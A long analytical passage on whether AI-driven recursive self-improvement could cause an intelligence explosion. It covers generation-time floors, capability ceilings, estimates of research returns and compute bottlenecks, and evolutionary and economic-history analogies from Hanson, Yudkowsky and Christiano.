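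The floor prevents a singularity, but progress is still fast. Once the floor is reached, growth is exponential again, with computers doubling in speed every month. That is about a 4,000-fold improvement a year, compared with about 40 per cent a year at the start.

If the minimum time between generations were three months, speeds would eventually rise 16-fold a year instead of 4,000-fold. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would set such a minimum by limiting how often companies can improve their research systems, but it would not limit how much better each new system is.

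### Can generation times keep falling?

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that contribute to AI progress have very different lengths. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while improving pretraining takes months. An AI agent can redesign its own harness, the software around the model, in seconds. But the very short loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that kept rewriting its harness without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of useful changes.

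Training time is the most obvious obstacle to shorter generations. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could complete its next run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. They argue that if each run can be somewhat shorter than the last, training time could eventually approach zero.

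AI progress could keep accelerating as training runs get shorter, but it isn't enough for each run to be shorter than the last. Runs of 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.25 months and 1.125 months get shorter each time but, if the pattern continues, never fall below one month, which limits how fast new generations can arrive. Eth and Davidson's argument requires runs to keep shrinking by a large enough factor, and they acknowledge that this might not be possible. They suggest that a different kind of AI might avoid long training altogether.

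*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In its simulations, retraining makes a software intelligence explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. The note concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent one. This is compatible with Ord's theorem if "explosion" means a period of accelerating progress. A minimum training time rules out infinite progress in a finite time, but progress can accelerate for years before generation times reach that minimum.

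Real research may not come in separate generations, since companies work on several models at once and a small efficiency gain can help researchers the day after someone finds it. Ord also considers a continuous version, in which the speed of progress depends on how capable AI was some fixed time earlier. This version can't produce a singularity either. Any minimum delay between making an improvement and benefiting from it in research rules one out, and it is hard to think of a physical process without such a delay.

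Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity is the default once models include generation times, though it looked like a curiosity in the continuous equations. His result is less relevant to whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because an explosion requires only that the growth rate rise rapidly for a period. He isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but that is a forecast that doesn't follow from the theorem.

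He doesn't consider slower kinds of growth safe either. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### What is the number measuring?

The equations treat capability as a single number, but researchers don't agree on what the number should be. Some would average a system's scores on many tasks. Chollet would instead measure how efficiently a system learns new tasks, so its score would depend on how much data and computing power it needed to learn them.

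Even if everyone agreed on which systems are more intelligent than others, the shape of the growth curve would depend on the scale used to measure intelligence, as it does with Elo ratings. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recounts this objection to the singularity, which the computer scientist Toby Walsh raised. For example, the same machines could score 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 on one scale, which is super-exponential growth. Taking base-2 logarithms of those scores gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is exponential growth, and taking logarithms again gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is linear growth.

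Ord shows that singularities are less sensitive to the choice of scale. If a measure goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. When two measures can only grow without limit together, either both have a singularity or neither does, even if only one grows exponentially. So the choice between a measure and its logarithm is less of a problem for whether there is a singularity than Walsh's objection suggests, although it remains a serious problem for claims that progress is accelerating.

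The agreement fails when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't, as in the earlier example of rescaling an intelligence score that can't rise above 1. The average number of tasks between a system's mistakes also has no maximum, and it becomes infinite once the system stops making mistakes. A graph of that number would show a singularity even if the system had only gone from nearly perfect to perfect at one kind of task.

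Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained singularities at the edge and at the centre, where values in the equations become infinite. It took physicists decades to establish that only the one at the edge was a coordinate singularity, meaning that it came from his choice of coordinates. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress, could mislead in a similar way. It estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI system fails too often. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, but the system might still be unable to learn on the job or think of original ideas.

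Efficiency, the measure in most of the equations above, has the same weakness. Unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but it might not make today's kind of AI better at work that nobody can score reliably. After an efficiency singularity, AI could therefore still be worse than people at some things.

The measurements can't show whether a singularity is coming. Suppose that a company's models improve by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Growth is accelerating, but if the pattern continues, capability A grows roughly as e<sup>0.05t²</sup>, with t in months, which is finite on every date. A singularity depends on what happens at every level of capability up to infinity, which nobody can measure in advance. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he would also want to know how the exponent is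 changing and how far generation times can fall.

### How an explosion could end

Even without a floor on generation times, capability might run into a ceiling. Ord lists several, and any of them could apply before the others:

- Intelligence itself may have limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- Matter and energy are limited. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and reaching the others would take a very long time.
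- Silicon chips may stop improving far below what physics allows.
- Neural networks may be a much less efficient way to use computing power than some unknown alternative.
- AI may lack the data to learn certain skills, especially ones that people find hard to put into words.
- The first AI in the loop may have flaws that stop progress before it reaches any of the other limits.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that AI beyond the human level would have to produce better training data than people have made, and that this would slow progress. But it argues that reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. AlphaGo Zero produced such data by playing Go against itself, though Go is a game with a clear winner.

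Nobody knows how far away the ceilings are. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates the limit for software, starting from the first AI that can do all AI research. Forethought guesses that training such a system would take between a hundred and a million times as much computation as a person uses while growing up and learning. It multiplies this by between ten thousand and ten billion to account for possible improvements on human learning. For example, people spend only part of their time studying anything relevant to their jobs, and much of what they study is badly explained. The result is room for software to become between a million and 10<sup>16</sup> times as efficient. Forethought admits to a fair amount of guesswork, and no measured improvement in training efficiency has come close to the upper figure.

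Acceleration would probably end long before progress did. In Forethought's model, r falls by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles, and reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is a trillion times the starting level, or 40 doublings away. Then r drops below 1 after about seven doublings, when software is about a hundred times as efficient as at the start. Software could still improve another ten-billion-fold, but each doubling would take longer than the last. Forethought acknowledges that this rule for how r declines is very specific and could be wrong in either direction.

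A ceiling can also be hard to detect while growth is still far from it. In the standard equation for the growth of a quantity A towards a maximum K, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), the percentage growth rate is still 99 per cent of its original value when A has reached 1 per cent of the ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, about 13 of the roughly 20 doublings between the two pass before the growth rate falls by 1 per cent. Measurements of AI capability are too rough for researchers to notice so small a change.

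Ord describes how an intelligence explosion might unfold if generation times have a minimum and capability has a maximum. While people do all the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Capability then levels off as it approaches its maximum. That maximum might be well below the limits of intelligence, so two explosions that started from different designs could end at different levels of capability.

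Suppose we add a ceiling to Solomonoff's example with a one-month floor, so that computers can never be more than a million times as fast as at the start. That is about 20 doublings. The first five take almost four years. The other 15 would take 15 months at one a month, and somewhat longer in practice because growth slows near the ceiling. Progress would look explosive in the fourth year, but the machines would have almost stopped improving by the seventh.

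## Do scarce computing power and harder problems slow the process?

People who expect gradual progress after AGI usually give two reasons: each improvement to AI is harder to find than the last, and finding it takes experiments on computer chips, which a company can't multiply as easily as it copies software. Hardly anyone denies that both obstacles exist, but people disagree about whether they are large enough to stop progress from accelerating as AI helps to improve AI.

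### Harder ideas in the chip industry

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

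This figure, which sceptics about an intelligence explosion often cite, supports their view less than it seems to. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. That makes the returns to research, r, roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1 for accelerating growth. For the cost of computing, Eth and Davidson report an r of about 7 for hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though they think both may be too high.

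Chip research got much harder, but chips improved faster than the difficulty grew. Progress didn't explode because people did the research, and better chips didn't produce more researchers. Their number grew by only about 7 per cent a year.

### Estimates of r for AI software

Eth and Davidson took most of their estimates for software from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. For image recognition, Epoch compared the growth in training efficiency between 2012 and 2022 with the growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields varied widely:

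| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

After several adjustments, Eth and Davidson's best guess for r was about 1 to 4. Better training methods combine with other software gains, such as better tools around a model, which might double r. New abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. But the estimates came from years when computing power was growing quickly, so Eth and Davidson lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed number of chips. This final range is largely a matter of judgement, and it includes both accelerating and slowing progress.

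*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains why growing computing power probably biases the estimates of r upwards. Software and hardware improved together, so some gains credited to researchers may have been possible only because they had more chips. The estimates also measure how efficiently companies train models, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them. Nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running models.

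Some past gains also can't be repeated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Once a company has made these improvements, it has to look for harder ones.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for language models in two ways. One estimate used the number of published papers to measure research effort, and its whole 90 per cent range was above 1. However, counting only papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For instance, many language models use a technique inspired by work on image recognition.

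Their other method used OpenAI's spending on computing power and its headcount from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year and research inputs grew slightly faster, which gives an r of about 0.96. This method leaves out academic research, where inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise the estimate.

Later work has not narrowed the range much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, argues that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which would make an intelligence explosion more likely. It argues that these analyses also left out innovations that work only when companies train larger models, which would make an explosion less likely. The paper describes the net effect as unclear.

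*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of how much algorithmic efficiency improves each year at the frontier. One study found a 2.5-fold improvement for pretraining alone, and another found a tenfold improvement for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs triple every year, 2.5-fold progress implies an r of about 0.8, and tenfold progress implies about 2.1. The paper's own calculation uses threefold progress, which makes r equal to 1.

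### Ten times the researchers, the same number of chips

Suppose an AI company has 100 researchers and enough chips for each to run one experiment a week. It then adds 900 AI researchers but no chips. If researchers and chips are perfect complements, like drivers and taxis, the new researchers add nothing because they have no experiments to run. If researchers and chips are substitutes, the new researchers can make up for the shortage of experiments, for example by checking the code for bugs before each run or working out on paper which ideas aren't worth testing.

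Economists measure how easily computing can replace researchers with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using 10 per cent more computing per researcher, σ is 1. Computing and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The table below shows how much faster research would go with more researchers and the same chips. The figures come from economists' standard formula, assuming that researchers and computing each account for half of research spending at the start.

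| σ | Ten times the researchers | A million times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 1,000 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | about 320,000 times | no limit |

With ten times the researchers, the fastest case is less than three times as fast as the slowest. With a million times as many, it is about 160,000 times as fast. We therefore can't learn much from companies that have grown tenfold about what would happen with millions of AI researchers.

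If σ is below 1, research can never go faster than the limit in the last column. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows once research is close to that limit. If σ is exactly 1, there is no limit, but extra researchers contribute less. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. On that assumption, fixing the number of chips cuts r to a third of its value, which brings all their estimates of r below 1.

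### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, computing prices and computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then examined how the companies changed their mix of researchers and computing as the relative price of the two changed.

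The baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that researchers and computing are strong substitutes. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their spending.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean perfect complements.

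The two estimates differ because computing got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, an experiment at that size costs ten times as much as before. The companies paid these higher costs and spent a larger share of their budgets on experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't do without experiments.

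If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r be above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Their calculation depends only on changes, so an error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio was constant. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one for large experiments could be badly wrong. An Epoch estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 into experiments and 10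 per cent into final training runs. That would make research computing about nine times training computing rather than a third of it, although the two sources may define research differently.

Whitfill and Wu report similar results in all their checks, but one check matters more than they suggest. When they calculated computing prices differently, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is slightly on the complements side of 1, although the margin of error includes 1.

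### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) answers the bottleneck argument. Sceptics had taken values of σ from other parts of the economy, such as 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson points out that such studies typically compare cases whose ratios of labour to capital differ by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change the ratio by many orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust these values, but it doesn't show that the true value is higher.

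He also argues that companies adapt. Factories that suddenly gain many workers can't use them all right away, but over the years they reorganise to suit a larger workforce. Fast-thinking AGIs might reorganise AI research within days or weeks. Factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, while an explosion would involve smarter workers too. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in their field were as good as the best employee. The median guess from this very small group was six times.

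Davidson's strongest reply concerns experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, provided that the models it tests stay at the same level of ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that these grow in size as fast as algorithms become more efficient. Davidson responds that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of chips. If large experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against perfect complements, but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers was also growing quickly.

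Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But some algorithms may only show their benefit at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available computing power, so progress stops if computing power stops growing. They add that companies may have found so many algorithms that depend on scale because they were building ever larger models. With a fixed number of chips, companies would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at small scale.

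Davidson's last argument is that low values of σ imply an implausibly low limit on the speed of progress. He finds it hard to believe that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers, with many ways to save computing power, could make progress less than ten times as fast as today. He therefore expects σ to be between about 0.83 and 1, which allows a speed-up of at least 32 times. But that calculation assumes computing accounts for half of research spending. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of two-thirds, the limit at a σ of 0.83 falls to about 8 times, which is below Davidson's threshold of ten. Davidson also acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

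Although he is one of the main defenders of a software explosion, he estimates only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite the bottleneck, software alone could increase effective training computing 100,000-fold within a year. Effective training computing is the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently software uses them.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine authors led by Tom Cunningham of METR, examines whether AI's present contribution to research is enough for progress to accelerate by itself. The paper represents AI development as a diagram in which arrows connect quantities such as research effort, software efficiency and model capability. An arrow's strength is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Multiplying the strengths of the arrows around a loop gives the strength of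 the whole loop.

In the main feedback loop, better software leads to more capable models, which then improve the software further. The faster research gets harder, the weaker this loop is. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate would keep rising without any more people or chips.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures a model's capability with a single score that Epoch calculates from many benchmarks. Judging by past models, a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency raises the ECI by about 0.065 points. If r is 1, a 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually produces another 1 per cent gain in efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if each 0.065-point rise in the ECI adds at least 1 per cent to research effort, or about 15 per cent for each full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain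 itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that a newer Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", but they think the loops are getting stronger.

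This conclusion is uncertain. The true figure may be well below 9 per cent, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and faster engineers don't speed up the parts of research that depend on chips. The recent figure could also be higher, because 9 per cent is an average over the whole period. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19 per cent, above the threshold.

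The threshold depends on r. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls from about 15 per cent to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. Faster-growing inputs would raise the threshold again. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

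A loop above the threshold might not stay there. AI may be much better at some parts of the work than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts. A spurt would end when the parts that AI can't improve held back the rest, as in Thorstad's point about bottlenecks.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. METR ran a similar test with NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000 each. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements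 cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors had by then also found many of the easy improvements, but their returns fell much more slowly.

### Loops that software can't shorten

All these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, which is unrealistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If computing power is the bottleneck, progress would continue at a pace set largely by the supply of chips. That would be gradual development in the sense used here, though it could be fast.

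AI could also help increase the supply of computing power. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes feedback loops in which AI leads to better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, which in turn lead to better AI. The hardware loops can add to the software loop, but they take much longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Even in a finished plant, an advanced chip takes about three months to make, so engineers who change the manufacturing process wait months for the results.

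Faster thinking shortens only part of the time needed to produce better chips. Suppose a new generation takes two years to design and three years to bring into production. If AI cuts the design work to a week, the cycle still takes just over three years. AI might also speed up construction through better planning or large numbers of robots, but building the robots would take time too.

Physical experiments have similar delays. An AI that designs a new material for chips has to test whether it works and how long it lasts, and heating a sample to age it faster can produce misleading results. Better simulations would reduce the number of tests, but engineers can trust a simulation only after checking it against real measurements.

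More capable models also earn more revenue, which pays for the chips and data that make the next models more capable. This loop already operates within AI companies, and in the model of Cunningham and colleagues it can accelerate progress even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. But companies still need sites and electricity for the chips they buy. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

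### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from experiments inside AI companies. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. If teams with a tenth of the computing power found nearly as many improvements, and these also worked in the largest models, the argument that computing power is a bottleneck would be much weaker. It would be much stronger if those teams found nine-tenths fewer improvements, or if their improvements failed in the largest models. Only a few companies have enough chips to test improvements in models that large.

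Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. This would be a cheaper substitute for an experiment that randomly varied both inputs.

Companies could also publish figures they already have. Estimating r requires data on the computing power used to train models since 2024 and on the amounts spent on researchers, experiments and AI agents. Almost no public data shows what companies spend on running AI agents for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting share, so outsiders can't tell whether the share grew to 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

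Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how much research effort increases with each gain in capability. A company could measure this by randomly giving some teams a new model and others the previous one, then comparing how much each group improved the company's software. The company would have to repeat the test with each new model, because the answer is probably changing.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the balance between feedback and difficulty with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. This number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, which is a reason not to rely on the pace of progress alone.

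## What do evolution and economic history suggest about the speed?

Most of the figures that would settle the dispute over chips and harder problems are not public, so people who argue about speed often turn to history. They compare AGI with the evolution of the human brain, the growth of the world economy, technologies that improved suddenly, and tools that people used to make better tools.

### From ape brains to human brains

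About three million years ago, human ancestors had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres, slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. Modern human brains average about 1,350, three times as large, which means brain size doubled every 1.9 million years. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that animal brains had earlier doubled about every 30 million years, so our ancestors' brains grew about 16 times as fast.

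Human abilities have changed far more than human brains, and most of that change came in the last 10,000 years, when brains didn't grow at all. Some people infer that a modest improvement to a mind can suddenly make it very powerful. If so, AI could improve abruptly, because the world's AI computing capacity more than triples every year.

AI Impacts doubts this inference. If extra hardware brought such large gains, developers would use as much of it as they could long before they reached AGI. Progress would then jump only if they suddenly became able to use more hardware. It is also unclear how much of humanity's success comes from cleverer individuals rather than from groups that share ideas through language.

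*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the human example. Yudkowsky imagined two observers discussing early hominids. One predicts that these animals will soon build machines as complicated as living cells. The other objects that chimpanzees share nearly all of the hominids' evolutionary history and should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The objection turned out to be wrong, though it sounds sensible. Yudkowsky admitted that the dialogue shows only that such a change is possible.

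His explanation was a cascade, in which one improvement leads to another. He guessed that hominids who became better at understanding others also became better at understanding themselves. This helped make language possible, language led to politics, and politics rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. Natural selection didn't need to speed up, because once it reached the first improvement, the others lay close by.

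Hanson replied that chimpanzees fell behind partly because species can't exchange useful genes. People can copy one another's inventions, so the first farmers and the first industrialists gained a smaller advantage over everyone else. He asked why one AI's improvements wouldn't soon spread to other AIs. Yudkowsky answered that even if AIs traded better brain algorithms, a person couldn't install one.

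Hanson's reply is stronger as an argument about who would get ahead than as an argument about speed. If improvements spread easily, no single AI is likely to get far ahead of the others. But AIs as a group might improve faster, because each could build on what the others had found.

### What evolution was selecting for

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be simulations of particular human brains, which now looks less likely because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain simulation. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Paul Christiano has since replaced him as the leading defender of gradual development. "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

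Christiano argued in 2018 that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution never selected them for it. A chimpanzee that is slightly better at passing on knowledge gains almost nothing itself, even if its descendants would eventually benefit enormously. Evolution doesn't select for future benefits, so it may have left simple and powerful improvements unused for millions of years. When circumstances changed and evolution began to favor those skills, the skills improved quickly.

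AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful. If a simple change would make a model much more useful, someone will probably find it and use it early. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, even if the human example looks abrupt.

His "slow" takeoff would still be very fast. He defines it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now. So his disagreement with Yudkowsky is mostly about how much warning the world would get.

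*Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines two claims behind Christiano's argument. It gives a 50 per cent probability to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30 per cent to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. If the claims were independent, the probability that both are true would be 15 per cent. The post calls these estimates very rough, but they show that Christiano's argument depends on more than evolution and engineers having different aims.

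Developers can miss simple improvements too. The post points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's models, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised early versions in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also shape a model's abilities only indirectly, by choosing a training process and a way to score the results, so they may spend years selecting for the wrong thing, as evolution did.

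Smooth improvement in one ability can also have accelerating effects. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly from the last one, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, people before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent the average is 20, and at 99 per cent it is 100. Culture can therefore start to accumulate quite suddenly even though the ability to copy improves gradually, whatever evolution is selecting for.

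Yudkowsky made a similar point in his 2021 response to Christiano. Evolution turned something like a chimpanzee into a human with relatively few genetic changes, and the result was better at an enormous range of tasks. He takes this to mean that some small design changes bring very general abilities, and that AI developers could stumble on one. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to limit early AI's effect on the economy, so output might not double in four years before developers find such a change.

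Evolution is therefore good evidence that a gradual process can produce sudden power, but it is a single case, so we can't infer from it how often that happens. Yudkowsky himself noted in 2008 that natural selection works very differently from human thought. Christiano's reply weakens the comparison but doesn't show that AI will develop gradually, since engineers might have different blind spots.

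### Hanson's growth modes

Economic history provides more than one case. Hanson divides it into three periods of roughly exponential growth, which he calls modes. Each mode grew much faster than the one before:

| Mode | Began | Time for the economy to double | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | a few million years ago | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 10,000 years ago | about 1,000 years | about 250 times |
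| Industry | a few hundred years ago | about 15 years | about 60 times |

For most of human history, nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so the size of the economy mainly reflected the number of people. Each transition to a new growth mode took less time than the economy had needed to double in the previous mode.

Econlib (2008) quotes Hanson as saying that growth within a mode can slow as innovators use up the easy ideas, or speed up as a larger economy lets people explore more ideas at once. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that a change of mode would take an unprecedented tool, and that machine intelligence at or above the human level would be enough.

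If the next speed-up is also between 60- and 250-fold, an economy that doubles every 15 years would start doubling every three weeks to three months. Hanson forecast a doubling time of a week to a month, and the difference seems to come from his starting point. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he estimated that the industrial economy was still speeding up and slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. Starting from six years, the same calculation gives nine days to five weeks.

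Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that each growth mode multiplied world output by a few hundred, which takes eight or nine doublings. The industrial economy has already doubled about that many times, so Hanson wrote that the data "weakly" suggest a new mode could begin within the next century. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes his conditions, which are that growth really comes in modes and that the next transition resembles the earlier ones.

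Two transitions are very little data for predicting a third. If speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold difference is the same distance, a standard statistical formula can estimate a range for the next one. Given past speed-ups of 250-fold and 60-fold, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance that the next will be between 36-fold and 420-fold, so that the economy would double in between about two weeks and five months. The 90 per cent range runs from a 20-fold slowdown, with the economy doubling every 300 years, to a 300,000-fold speed-up, with it doubling every 26 minutes.

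The formula also assumes that there will be another transition. Two earlier transitions show that growth rates can rise enormously and stay high, which is evidence against treating 3 per cent a year as fixed. But they don't show that AGI would raise growth rates again.

Hanson sometimes adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. The doubling time then falls from 30 million years to 250,000, a 120-fold speed-up that fits the pattern well. But brain size is doubling in the first mode and economic output in the next, so it is doubtful whether this counts as a third transition of the same kind.

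### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which growth accelerates continuously instead of in steps. A larger population has more inventors, and everyone can use an invention once somebody has made it. Better technology then feeds more people, and the population grows until incomes fall back to subsistence. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, the percentage growth rate of the population P is proportional to P itself:

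dP/dt = cP<sup>2</sup>

This is the earlier growth equation with an exponent of 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last and P reaches infinity on a definite date. Such growth is called hyperbolic. The 1960 extrapolation that predicted an infinite population in 2026 had the same basic shape.

*Hyperbolic growth*, a post by Christiano, lists how long world output took to double since the year 0. The last column shows what would have happened if each doubling had taken exactly half as long as the one before:

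| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Years if each took half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 | 500 |
| 1765 | 200 | 250 |
| 1860 | 100 | 125 |
| 1900 | 40 | 63 |
| 1940 | 40 | 31 |
| 1960 | 20 | 16 |
| 1975 | 15 | 8 |
| 1995 | 20 | 4 |

For such a simple rule, the match is good until about 1960. If the last column continued forever, its times would add up to 2,000 years, so output should have become infinite around the year 2000, but growth slowed instead.

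Kremer's model suggests why. As people became richer, they had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to more inventors. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says that output could hardly double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility, but adds that this limit might not apply if machines can replace human labour. Better ideas could then lead to more researchers again, as in the models of AI research described earlier.

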